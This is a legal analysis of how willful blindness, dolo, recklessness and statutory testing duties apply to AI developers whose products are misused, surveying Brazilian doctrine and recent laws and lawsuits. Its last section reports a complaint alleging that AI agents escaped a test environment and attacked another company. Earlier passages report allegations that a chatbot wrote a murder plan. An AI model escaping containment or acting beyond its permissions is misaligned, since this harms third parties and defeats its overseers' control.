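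The results apply only partly to companies. The participants were individuals dividing a few dollars, and they risked only feeling mean. Their information was free and always correct, whereas a fraud check costs money and wrongly flags some honest customers. The experiments also measured generosity, and declining to give a stranger four extra dollars is very different from helping a thief.

Some of the differences probably make companies worse. Ignorance can give a company a legal defence as well as a clear conscience, and a manager who decides not to look may be protecting a bonus. Others should make companies better, since they have auditors, safety staff and reputations, and an engineer may offer to look without being asked. The experiments make it plausible that a rule rewarding ignorance will produce more of it, but they can't show how much more, or whether negligence liability would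 be the best remedy.

### The stigma of calling it blindness

Supporters of constructive knowledge sometimes say that a careless developer "blinded itself" or "closed its eyes", phrases that appeal because they make an omission sound like an act. But a company that should have looked for misuse and didn't may never have suspected any. Calling it willfully blind accuses its managers of something close to lying. In Brazil, the label can turn culpa (negligence) into dolo (intent) and an acquittal into a conviction, which is why Bottini objects to it so strongly.

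The Privy Council made the same distinction in a civil case, Royal Brunei. "Carelessness is not dishonesty," it wrote, and it judged honesty mostly by what a person actually knew, not by what a reasonable person would have known. It also said that an honest person does not deliberately avoid asking questions for fear of the answers. The manager who refused the afternoon's check might fail that test, but a competitor who never thought of running one would not.

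Treating deliberate ignorance as intent can also hurt victims. Liability insurance often excludes deliberate wrongdoing, so if a court finds that a company acted deliberately, the company may have less money to pay them. Executives will also fight a finding of dishonesty harder than a finding that their company should have spent $1,000 on a check, and a victim who has lost his savings can't easily afford a long trial.

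Most of the case for constructive knowledge does not depend on calling it "knowledge". A civil court can find that the company "should have known", the phrase some recent statutes use, and order it to repay the father without deciding whether the manager deliberately avoided finding out. But the argument does not support convicting her of knowingly helping a fraudster. A statute that says "knowingly" requires that she actually knew, while her expertise, her access to the evidence and the low cost of testing are only reasons why she ought to have known.

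## The view that recklessness or a written duty to test should replace the doctrine

Supporters of a high bar and supporters of constructive knowledge disagree about which kinds of ignorance should count as knowledge, but some lawyers think no kind should. They would drop the doctrine of willful blindness and judge a developer either by the risk it actually saw or by whether it ran the tests a statute required.

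Lawyers who would judge a developer by the risk it saw think the existing categories are enough. A developer that saw a serious risk of misuse and went ahead may have been reckless under U.S. law, or have acted with dolo eventual (acceptance of the risk) under Brazilian law. If it saw no such risk, it was at most negligent. Lucchesi argues that a court can't treat ignorance as knowledge.

### Dolo without will

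The fullest defence of this position comes from Luís Greco, the jurist who asked what crime a driver commits if he neglects to look inside the car. Most textbooks define dolo (intent) as knowing and wanting the elements of an offence, but Greco's *Dolo sin voluntad* (2017) defines it as knowledge alone.

He starts by asking why the law treats dolo so much more harshly than culpa (negligence). Most offences have no negligent version, nobody can be guilty of a negligent attempt, and where the law punishes both, dolo carries a much heavier sentence. Any element of dolo should help justify that difference.

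Greco thinks knowledge matters because it gives people control over what they are doing. People who know what they are doing are more dangerous than people who don't, and more likely to reconsider if the law threatens them, so it makes sense to concentrate on deterring them. They are also more responsible for the result, because they decided whether to risk it.

Wanting the result doesn't add any control. Greco borrows the example of a businessman who damages the brakes of a truck carrying two of his employees. He wants one of them, his lover's husband, to die and fervently hopes the other will be fine. If both die, it would be odd to call one death intentional and the other negligent. Wanting the result also can't make up for a lack of control. If a novice with an ordinary pistol fires at an enemy from very far away, most scholars find dolo because he wants to kill. Greco does not, because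 the novice doesn't know that a death is at all likely.

Greco therefore recognises only one form of dolo, which is knowing that the result is probable. Eduardo Viana defends a similar account in *Dolo como vontade?*. Under either account, a manager who is indifferent to fraud and one who hopes that fraudsters will prefer a cheaper rival both have dolo if they recognised the same serious danger. But a manager who believes, rather than just hopes, that the fraudsters have gone elsewhere doesn't know that fraud is probable.

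### Why Greco rejects deliberate ignorance

Ragués i Vallès, in *Mejor no saber*, defends a separate category of deliberate ignorance for people who suspect they may be doing harm and stay ignorant so that they can plead ignorance later. The law would treat them the same as people with dolo. In his *Commentary to the Article by Ramón Ragués* (2013), Greco replies that the category is unnecessary in many of the cases where Spanish courts have used it, because the defendant already had dolo. In one case he discusses, a courier took a large amount of cash to a tax haven and pleaded ignorance about the money. Where the category goes beyond dolo, Greco finds it unacceptable.

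Feijoo Sánchez, in *Mejor no saber….más*, also places decisions made in doubt within dolo eventual, and argues that someone who sees that they may be about to commit an offence must hold back, act differently or take extra precautions. Ragués i Vallès concedes something to these critics in his reply, *A modo de contrarréplica*, whose subtitle refers to the "difficult fit" between deliberate ignorance and the dominant theory of fault.

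On Greco's view, the voice-copying manager's refusal to check the fifty accounts is only evidence of what she already thought. If she knew that fraud was probable, she had dolo before the engineer's offer. If she didn't know, refusing the offer could not give her dolo.

This approach can favour people who care very little about others. Greco discusses an example from the German scholar Günther Jakobs in which two terrorists in a car decide to ram a police roadblock. One realises that there may be an officer behind the patrol cars and leaves the outcome to chance. The other thinks so little of police officers that the possibility never occurs to him. An officer is there and barely survives. If dolo requires actual knowledge, only the first man is guilty of attempted homicide, a result Jakobs considers unjustifiable.

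Greco answers that nobody has yet shown that indifference is as serious as control. Moraes (2025), in *O psicológico e o normativo na imputação subjetiva dolosa*, agrees that acts done in blindness don't yet deserve the harsher blame. They are probably right about criminal punishment, because otherwise a court would be punishing the second man for his character. But for AI developers this has the uncomfortable result that a founder who has never thought about fraud victims has a better defence than one who worries about them.

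### A developer who knows only the statistics

Greco's examples involve one dangerous act and one or two victims, whereas a developer often knows only that a small proportion of its customers will misuse the product. Suppose the voice-copying company knows that one in 10,000 of its customers is a fraudster. With 1,000 customers, the chance of at least one fraudster is about 10 percent. With 10,000 it is 63 percent, and with 200,000 at least one fraudster is practically certain. If dolo meant knowing that some fraud was more likely than not, growing to about 7,000 customers would be enough for the company to have it.

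Greco leaves open how probable the result must be, and the four definitions he mentions would treat this company differently:

- Herzberg looks at whether the danger is immediate and unshielded. Good safeguards would therefore help the company, and deleting the recordings would hurt it.
- Puppe looks at whether the conduct would be a rational strategy for producing the result. Selling a service to 200,000 strangers is an absurd strategy for robbing one particular father, but a very reliable one for getting somebody robbed.
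- Sancinetti requires only that the result not be improbable. This would cover almost any large service if the court counted all its customers together.
- Souza Santos requires a probability above 50 percent, leaving out the victim's ability to protect himself. The company could not count on the father to phone his daughter before sending the money.

Control seems a better test than any of these percentages. A company that knows only the overall rate of fraud can't stop the fraudsters without finding them or closing the service, whereas one that knows which account is suspicious can suspend it in a minute. On this test, statistical foresight alone would fall short of dolo, but ignoring a warning about a particular account might not.

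The American definition of recklessness deals with the problem more directly, because it requires the risk to be unjustifiable as well as substantial. A developer may be justified in risking twenty fraudsters among 200,000 customers if its service is useful and it takes sensible precautions, but not if it refuses to spend an afternoon looking for them. Recklessness could also cover the biology developer who sees a 5 percent chance that a customer is making a weapon.

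If a statute says "knowingly", however, an American court can't replace knowledge with recklessness. The legislature would have to amend the statute or create a lesser offence of recklessly helping a criminal. Until it does, abandoning willful blindness means acquitting some people whom courts now convict. A Brazilian court doesn't need a new statute where dolo eventual already satisfies the intent requirement.

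Brazil holds companies criminally liable mainly for environmental offences, and most scholars are reluctant to extend that liability without express legislation. A prosecutor in a fraud case would therefore have to prove dolo (intent) against the manager or another individual. Paiva, in *Análise da responsabilidade penal em face de condutas lesivas*, reports the view that the Penal Code and the Consumer Code already cover harm from AI without difficulty, since a programmer, manufacturer or user is behind every crime. Paiva, however, thinks new forms of liability are needed, which don't always have to involve prison.

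### Writing the duty down

The second alternative is a written duty to test. A legislature would require developers to run specified tests, keep records and act on reports of misuse, and would penalise those that didn't, even if nobody came to harm. Liability wouldn't depend on what anyone thought, so the founder who never thinks about fraud would still have to run the tests.

A written duty to test would give developers fair warning, and regulators could prove most breaches from documents. It would also answer Badaró and Bottini's complaint about criminal courts enforcing anti-laundering procedures, because a regulator could punish the breach itself without accusing anyone of laundering or fraud.

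De Filippo (2026), in *Inteligência artificial e direito penal*, would make some of these duties part of criminal law. De Filippo is a judge in São Paulo whose court tries laundering and organised crime. He starts from the premise that today's AI systems can't be criminally liable, because they lack meaningful conduct and culpability, and punishing them would serve no legitimate purpose. He therefore looks at the people around the system. Convicting them of culpa is difficult when an algorithm behaves unpredictably, since negligence depends on what a person could have foreseen. He proposes three new offences to protect what he calls algorithmic safety:

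1. Using a prohibited AI system.
2. Possessing a prohibited AI system for one's own use.
3. Failing to carry out periodic algorithmic audits of a high-risk AI system.

The third offence is breach of a duty to test. It avoids the problem of unpredictability because the wrong is the missing audit, not some later harm. Unless the statute also punished culpa, the prosecutor would still have to prove dolo, but only with respect to the audit. A manager who knew an audit was due and cancelled it would have dolo, whatever she believed about her customers.

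Such an offence might not help the father much. An algorithmic audit examines how a system behaves, and the voice-copying service worked as intended. The company could pass the audit while fraudsters held several of its busiest accounts. The duty would also have to cover customers and complaints to prevent this kind of misuse.

There is also a case for keeping these duties out of criminal law. Pedro Sousa, in a dissertation on hiring algorithms, concludes that people who develop or operate an algorithm they know to be racially discriminatory can commit the crime of racism through dolo eventual. Yet he argues for a regulatory response, partly because individual offenders and victims are hard to identify. De Filippo also regards criminal law as a last resort, but thinks it must adapt to new technological risks. A fine seems sufficient for a single missed audit, but a criminal penalty is easier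 to justify when someone repeatedly cancels audits after warnings from the regulator.

### One company, three routes

Suppose a statute requires voice-copying services to check their fifty busiest accounts every month, keep recordings for ninety days and investigate written reports of fraud within a week. The voice-copying company has done none of this. The table shows what a prosecutor, a regulator or the father would have to prove.

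| Route | What must be proved | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Willful blindness, for a crime of knowingly helping a fraudster | The manager thought it highly probable that a customer was a fraudster, and deliberately avoided confirming it | The banks' letters may have left her with only a suspicion |
| Recklessness, for a crime that requires no more | She consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do | There may be no such crime |
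| Dolo eventual, on the usual Brazilian reading | She foresaw fraud as possible and accepted it | She may say she trusted that it wouldn't happen |
| Dolo, on Greco's account | She knew that fraud was probable | Nobody has settled how probable it must be |
| Breach of the statute, in a regulator's case | The statute applied to the company, which did not do what it required | The fine may be too small to matter |
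| Breach of the statute, in the father's claim | The same, and also that the breach caused his loss and that the law lets him sue for it | The missing recordings make it harder to prove causation |

In each criminal case, the prosecutor must also prove that the manager's conduct helped the fraudster. For willful blindness, refusing the engineer's offer to look is the act of avoidance. For recklessness, the offer shows that the company could have reduced the risk cheaply, which makes the risk harder to justify. On the usual Brazilian reading, the manager's refusal suggests that she accepted the fraud, while on Greco's account the offer matters only as evidence of what she knew. The regulator doesn't need the offer, because the company would have broken the statute without it.

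Small changes in the facts also affect the routes differently. If the manager had never opened the banks' letters and had no other reason to suspect fraud, the criminal cases against her would probably fail, but the company would still have breached the statute. If instead the company had done everything the statute required, but the fraudster had the fifty-first busiest account and the manager left him alone because he paid on time, despite strongly suspecting him, a prosecutor might have a good case even though the regulator would have none.

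### The border with conscious negligence

Dolo eventual is a poor replacement for willful blindness if courts can't tell it from conscious negligence, where the person trusts that the harm won't happen. Moraes cites a 2019 search that found 29 Supreme Court rulings mentioning both dolo and conscious negligence, only 18 of which analysed the distinction. One suggested reason for the limited debate is that juries try intentional killings, so judges seldom have to explain the distinction. Greco notes that one German scholar has proposed 26 indicators for finding dolo. He also points out that a defendant can always deny having accepted the result, and a judge has no direct way to check.

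One reply is to draw the line by the degree of danger. Moraes would first require proof, as a matter of fact, that the defendant was at least minimally aware of the danger. The judge would then decide whether the danger was intense enough for dolo. In the manager's case, the court would look at what she had learned from the letters and how serious the threat was. Judges would still disagree about how much danger is enough, but both sides could see the danger they were arguing about.

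Rezende (2022), in *A teoria cognitiva do dolo e o alargamento do poder de punir*, objects that this makes dolo too broad. Rezende and Greco both discuss a farmer who bets everything he owns that he can shoot a hat off a woman's head without hurting her, and kills her. Greco finds dolo because the farmer knew the danger. Rezende replies that the farmer plainly lost control, since the result was the opposite of what he was trying to achieve. In Rezende's view, people control events through conscious will, which knowledge only guides, so dropping the will requirement removes one of the limits on punishment for dolo.

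Greco can partly answer that courts applying his account would acquit the novice who fires from an enormous distance. He thinks they would also acquit many drivers whom Brazilian courts now treat as having dolo after fatal accidents. But Rezende points out that a court could require both an intense danger and an acceptance of the result, which would protect the drivers and the farmer. Rezende has the better argument if the aim is to limit punishment.

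The dispute matters most for a developer that tries hard to prevent misuse and knows that its safeguards often fail. Like the farmer, it is trying to prevent the harm. Rezende would be inclined to call this culpa, while Greco would find dolo if the remaining danger was great enough. They would rarely disagree about a developer with good safeguards, because they make the harm less probable.

### Risks the drafters didn't foresee

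A written duty covers only what its drafters thought of. A statute about copied voices may not mention copied faces, and a company can run every test on the list while ignoring a danger the list omits. Supporters can reply that a regulator could update the list faster than a legislature, and that a duty to investigate credible reports would work for new kinds of misuse. The banks' letters would trigger that duty whether the fraudsters had copied voices, faces or handwriting. Victims could still sue for negligence where the statute didn't apply.

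Each of these replies has a drawback. The more general the duty becomes, the less warning developers get, and a duty to take "reasonable steps" hardly differs from negligence. Legislators may also remove a duty before it takes effect. A Senado Federal report on Brazil's AI bill records an amendment that would have deleted the provisions on preliminary assessment.

A written duty could also lead to the same mistake that Brazilian critics found in laundering cases. Once the law requires a check, prosecutors may treat skipping it as proof of dolo towards whatever crime the check would have revealed. The statute could prevent this by stating that a breach alone does not prove knowledge of a customer's crime.

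Even a well-drafted duty would leave the existing criminal offences in place. A company might run every required test, while a manager leaves the report unread because she expects it to name her best customers. If the statute requires companies to act on test results, the regulator can fine the company. But if those customers have stolen millions, prosecutors will also want to charge the manager with helping them. In Brazil, Greco would convict her if she knew the thefts were probable. Under an American statute that uses the word "knowingly", the prosecutor would still need the doctrine of willful blindness, unless the legislature had made recklessness enough.

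## What current AI laws and lawsuits require developers to know

Legislatures have begun to set widely different fault standards for AI companies. A Texas act requires intent, while a British criminal offence depends on what a reasonable person would think. Neither uses the two-part test of willful blindness, nor do the laws and bills whose standards fall between them. The doctrine matters more under older, general laws about helping criminals, which prosecutors are now trying to apply to AI developers.

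### Intent in Texas

Texas's AI act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires very little of developers. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to" incite people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Its ban on systems for making child sexual abuse images or deepfake pornography covers only a developer whose "sole intent" is to produce or distribute such material or to help others produce it, so an app that also retouches ordinary photos might not be covered.

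Willful blindness can substitute for knowledge but not for purpose, so proving it wouldn't help the state attorney general, who alone can sue under the act. The act also protects a defendant when "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way. The manager of the voice-copying company could know exactly what the fraudster was doing and still not be liable under the act, though the general criminal law would still apply to her.

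Texas law addresses the worry that liability discourages testing. A court can't hold a company liable for a violation that the company discovers through user feedback, testing or red-teaming. An internal review gives the same protection if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The clause doesn't require the company to fix what it finds, although a separate clause gives it 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue. The protection would be more useful in a law that punished carelessness, because the main bans on developers require intent, and a company usually knows what it intended without testing.

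### A thirty-day clock in California

California's law on deepfake pornography is much stricter. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), in force since January 2026, people shown in fake sexual images can sue whoever created and intentionally published them, if that person "knows, or reasonably should know" that the people shown did not consent or were minors. They can also sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" this conduct. Because recklessness is enough, they don't need the willful blindness doctrine. Husak and Callender's objection from legality doesn't apply, since the statute itself sets the lower threshold, and the claim is civil in any case.

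The law also makes it risky to ignore complaints. Suppose a developer rents its general-purpose image model to an app that digitally undresses women. The developer is probably enabling a "deepfake pornography service", which the law defines as one whose primary purpose is to create such images, even though it doesn't run the service itself. If a victim or a public prosecutor sends the developer sufficient evidence and it doesn't stop supplying the app within 30 days, the court presumes that it knowingly or recklessly helped.

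Leaving the email unread doesn't protect the developer, because the period starts on the day the developer receives the evidence. Hiding the address does little to help either, since victims have to use the company's designated channel only if the company displays it prominently. Until such an email arrives, though, a victim has to prove knowledge or recklessness in the ordinary way.

The California law raises the maximum statutory damages from $50,000 to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Malice includes despicable conduct in "knowing disregard" of the victim's rights, which means being aware of the probable harmful consequences and deliberately failing to avoid them. Definitions of willful blindness use similar words, but a willfully blind defendant deliberately avoids knowledge of the harm rather than failing to avoid the harm itself. The malice definition is closer to Greco's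 account of dolo (intent), in which knowing that the result is probable is enough.

### British offences that don't start from knowledge

Parliament has gone further than California and used a reasonableness test in criminal law. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", such as a program that produces fake nudes. The prosecutor has to prove that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the developer had made or supplied the thing for that use, but not that the developer intended or knew of it. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

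The developer has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making such images without consent. If a similar offence covered copied voices, the voice-copying company would struggle to use this defence, because checking fifty accounts in an afternoon is a reasonable step by almost any standard.

Brazilian critics accuse their judges of stretching dolo (intent) to punish people who lacked actual knowledge. Parliament has done this openly by writing the standard into law, so the critics' legality objection doesn't apply. Their objection about blame still does, because a person could go to prison over a tool whose likely use he honestly failed to see.

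When a company commits the offence, a director or manager is also guilty only if it happened with that person's "consent or connivance". In *Huckerby v Elliott* (1970), an English judge described a conniving director as one who is well aware of what is going on and lets it continue. A court might treat a director who deliberately shut his eyes the same way, so willful blindness could matter to a director's guilt even though the company's guilt doesn't depend on it.

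General-purpose image models will be the difficult cases. A reasonable person probably wouldn't think that a developer supplies such a model for making fake nudes just because it can make them. They might if the developer advertised the feature or kept supplying a version that people used for little else.

A companion offence in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, not yet in force, covers tools for making child sexual abuse images and carries a maximum of five years in prison. Someone accused of possessing or supplying such a tool has a defence if they prove that they "did not know, and did not have cause to suspect" what it was. This defence would fail for a willfully blind supplier, since anyone who thinks a fact highly probable has cause to suspect it. It might also fail for a supplier who suspected nothing but had good reason to.

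Someone who makes or adapts the tool can't use this defence, but the prosecutor must show that they did so "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" abuse images. *Online Safety*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes the offence as aimed partly at models optimised to produce this material.

An offence of possession could also catch a developer that is checking whether its model is dangerous. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can therefore permit relevant organisations to possess these tools for purposes such as testing. The same act creates a separate offence of carrying out certain internet activities with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. Since that offence requires intent, Parliament evidently chose not to require it of the toolmakers.

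### A shield for careless developers in Illinois

Under a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the developer of a frontier model (one trained with very large amounts of computing power) would not be liable for "critical harms" that it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause". The developer would also have to publish a safety protocol and a report on its tests. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be criminal if a human did it.

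OpenAI has supported the bill, as PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports. But the bill has stalled, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22, 2026.

A willfully blind developer would normally lose this shield, because someone who thinks a massacre is highly probable and carries on is reckless. A developer that noticed a smaller but still substantial risk would normally lose it too, unless the risk was justified. But the bill would protect a developer that never noticed a danger any competent expert would have seen. The families of a hundred victims could then get nothing from a careless company. This undermines the argument that victims don't need a low criminal threshold because they can sue for negligence.

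The publication requirements would force developers to do some checking, because the protocol has to summarise how the developer tests for foreseeable critical harms and how it will monitor for them. But the bill requires the developer to have followed the protocol "prior to the release" of the model. On that wording, a company that stopped monitoring a month after release could keep its shield unless it was reckless. Even a reckless company might keep the shield by arguing that a terrorist, not the company, had caused the deaths.

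A different bill with a similar name did become law. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Written duties like these could replace the willful blindness doctrine for regulators.

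The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer identifies an incident, so a developer that never identifies one never has to report it. Independent audits could help address this weakness. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

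### Notice in Europe and Brazil

Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) exempts a company that stores users' content from liability for illegal material if it has no "actual knowledge" of the material and removes it promptly on learning of it. In a claim for damages, the company must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. A sufficiently precise complaint gives the company knowledge, but a general awareness that some users break the law does not. Article 7 lets a company investigate its own service in good faith without losing the exemption.

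The act doesn't mention willful blindness. A company that sees obvious signs of misuse and chooses not to look further would probably lose the exemption in a damages claim, because it was already aware of those signs. Even then, national law would decide whether it was liable. The exemption also fits AI developers badly, because it covers content that users supply, while a chatbot's answer comes from the developer's own model.

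Brazil's Supreme Court moved away from a knowledge test altogether in June 2025. A 2014 law had made internet platforms liable for most user posts only if they disobeyed a court order. The court held this partly unconstitutional and set out new rules of civil liability, to apply until Congress legislates:

- **Notice.** A platform is generally liable if it leaves criminal or otherwise unlawful content online after someone reports it. For offences against a person's honour, such as defamation, the old rule about court orders still applies.
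- **Presumed liability.** The platform is liable without any report for unlawful content in paid advertisements and boosted posts, or content that networks of bots spread, unless it shows that it acted diligently and in reasonable time.
- **Systemic failure.** The platform must take adequate measures against the gravest content, including terrorism and child sexual abuse. A single post that slips through does not prove a failure.

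The court introduced willful blindness into its criminal case law in the Mensalão trial, but it did not rely on it here. None of the rules requires proof of what anyone at the platform thought, and the third resembles negligence. How far the rules apply to AI developers is uncertain, because they also concern third-party content.

Brazil's Congress has not settled the question. The Senate has passed a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, but on October 1, 2026 it was still before the Chamber of Deputies with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). In June, Lins reported that the Chamber's president was waiting for a deal with the Senate (*Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026)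 reported that Congress had put off the vote until after the elections.

Regulators have acted under existing law. In January 2026 federal prosecutors, the data protection authority and the consumer protection secretariat jointly told the social network X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of people without their consent. They didn't need to show what X had known, but their warning made it hard for X to claim ignorance afterwards.

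| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Who is covered | Fault element | Would willful blindness satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | Civil, in force | Developers and deployers | "Intentionally aims"; "sole intent" | No |
| California AB 621, main wrong | Civil, in force | People who create or publish deepfake pornography | "Knows, or reasonably should know" | Yes, but negligence is enough |
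| California AB 621, helping | Civil, in force | Anyone who helps them | "Knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" | Yes, but recklessness is enough |
| UK offence on fake intimate images | Criminal, in force | Makers and suppliers of the tools | What a reasonable person would consider | Not needed, except perhaps against managers |
| UK offence on child abuse images | Criminal, not yet in force | Possessors and suppliers of the tools | Defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect | Yes, it defeats the defence |
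| Illinois SB 3444 | Bill, stalled | Frontier developers | Shield unless they acted "intentionally or recklessly" | Normally, because it is also reckless |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Companies that store users' content | "Actual knowledge"; for damages, also awareness of telling facts | Probably for damages, otherwise unclear |
| Brazilian platform ruling | Civil, in force | Internet platforms | Notice, presumed liability or systemic failure | Not needed |

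Most of these rules require either more than knowledge or less, so the willful blindness doctrine makes little difference to them. Only the European exemption comes close to a test of knowledge alone, and it was written for hosting companies.

### Could OpenAI be an accomplice to murder?

General criminal law is a separate question, which Florida is testing. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest.

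Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. He said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) relies on the Florida rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it.

But ChatGPT is not a person, so the theory works only if someone at the company had a guilty mind. Florida's standard jury instruction on accomplices requires "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". Proof that an employee had read Ikner's messages and done nothing would not necessarily meet that standard, so proof that employees had avoided reading them would be even weaker evidence of intent.

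Florida also punishes manslaughter by "culpable negligence", which doesn't require knowledge of the killer's plan. That charge would better fit an accusation of recklessly poor safeguards, although a prosecutor would have to prove that the company's conduct caused the deaths.

OpenAI's public account suggests that nobody at the company noticed Ikner before the shooting. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* quotes a spokesperson as saying that, after learning of the shooting, the company identified an account probably belonging to the suspect and gave the information to the police. This leaves open whether an automated system had flagged the conversations earlier and, if so, what happened to the warning.

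Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats to harm others and on reporting possible crimes to the police, with the dates of any changes. They also asked for organisation charts from three dates, which would help show who was responsible. A policy that told staff not to review credible threats would be a much better starting point for a willful blindness case than the chat logs, because the logs mostly show what Ikner was thinking.

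In September Uthmeier announced that he would seek new criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to News Service of Florida's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He may only want heavier sentences, but the proposal suggests some doubt about whether existing accomplice law covers OpenAI.

Three civil suits over the shooting are pending in a Florida federal court. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If the court accepts either argument, it may never need to decide what OpenAI knew or should have known.

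Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it. The suit also alleges that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. That claim is about the product's design, so it could succeed even if nobody at OpenAI knew about her.

### What states say the company should have known

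State governments have mostly sued OpenAI for deceiving the public. Florida was the first to sue, in June 2026, claiming that the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, "knowingly released" ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*). Florida Attorney General Uthmeier also accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. If that is true, OpenAI actually knew of the warnings, and the state does not need to argue willful blindness to them. In September, Uthmeier asked the court to restrict OpenAI's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

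On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about a harmful product. The alleged harms include helping with violence and suicide, encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The complaints cite whistleblowers and internal watchdogs as a reason OpenAI, in Bernard and Hendrix's words, "should be aware" of the dangers. The complaints also accuse the company of rushing out models without enough testing.

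"Should be aware" describes constructive knowledge, which may be enough for a consumer protection claim. Idaho's consumer protection statute covers businesses that know, or with due care should know, that they are engaging in a deceptive practice. Arizona's consumer fraud statute allows civil penalties for "wilful" violations, but it counts a violation as wilful if the business knew or should have known that its conduct was prohibited. If an Arizona court found OpenAI's conduct "wilful" under this statute, the finding could therefore rest on ordinary carelessness, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a finding of willful blindness.

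Deception cases also differ in what the knowledge is about. The state has to show that the company's statements about its product were misleading, but it doesn't have to connect the company to any particular user's crime.

A suit that four nonprofits filed in November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX relies on knowledge that is even more general. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies know their systems don't consistently behave as intended, and know of no reliable way to control them. Much of the evidence is warnings from the companies' own executives. Altman, for example, said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

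These public warnings are good evidence that the companies knew AI could be dangerous, so "willful blindness" describes them poorly. But if courts give the warnings much weight, an executive who discusses the risks openly will be worse off than one who keeps quiet, the same problem that arises with internal testing.

### Copyright claims before and after *Cox*

Courts have ruled in copyright cases on what AI developers must know. The *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI partly for contributing to infringement by users who got chatbots to reproduce its articles. In April 2025 a federal judge in New York, Sidney Stein, refused to dismiss that claim. He held that it was enough at that stage to allege that the companies knew or had reason to know of users' infringement, and he did not require the newspaper to identify specific infringing users.

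The judge was deciding only whether the claim could go forward, not whether it was true. The "reason to know" standard requires only constructive knowledge, so a developer could be liable under it without having been willfully blind. After *Cox*, decided a year later, a contributory infringement claim is unlikely to succeed based on what the developer knew unless there is also proof that the developer induced infringement or provided a service tailored to it.

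### "Ignored or missed"

California's suit against OpenAI contains the most revealing language about knowledge, but it concerns the actions of OpenAI's own AI agents rather than facilitated misuse. The agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because no user asked them to do it, the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI helped a criminal, and the law of secondary liability doesn't apply.

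The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, makes its central allegation about knowledge in a few words. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Depending on what happened inside the company, that phrase could describe any of these:

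1. An employee saw the signs, understood that agents had escaped, and did nothing. This is actual knowledge.
2. An employee saw the signs, thought an escape highly probable, and made sure that nobody confirmed it. This is willful blindness.
3. An employee saw the signs, recognised a serious risk of an escape, and let the tests continue. This may be recklessness.
4. Nobody saw or understood the signs, although a careful company would have. This is negligence.

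"Ignored" covers the first three and "missed" covers the fourth. A prosecutor who had to prove knowledge would have to choose between the two words, because a jury that found only the fourth would have to acquit. The attorney general can use both because the suit is civil. The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law, which generally doesn't require proof of intent, and that the company's practices are a public nuisance. The state may also not know yet which word is accurate. It accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

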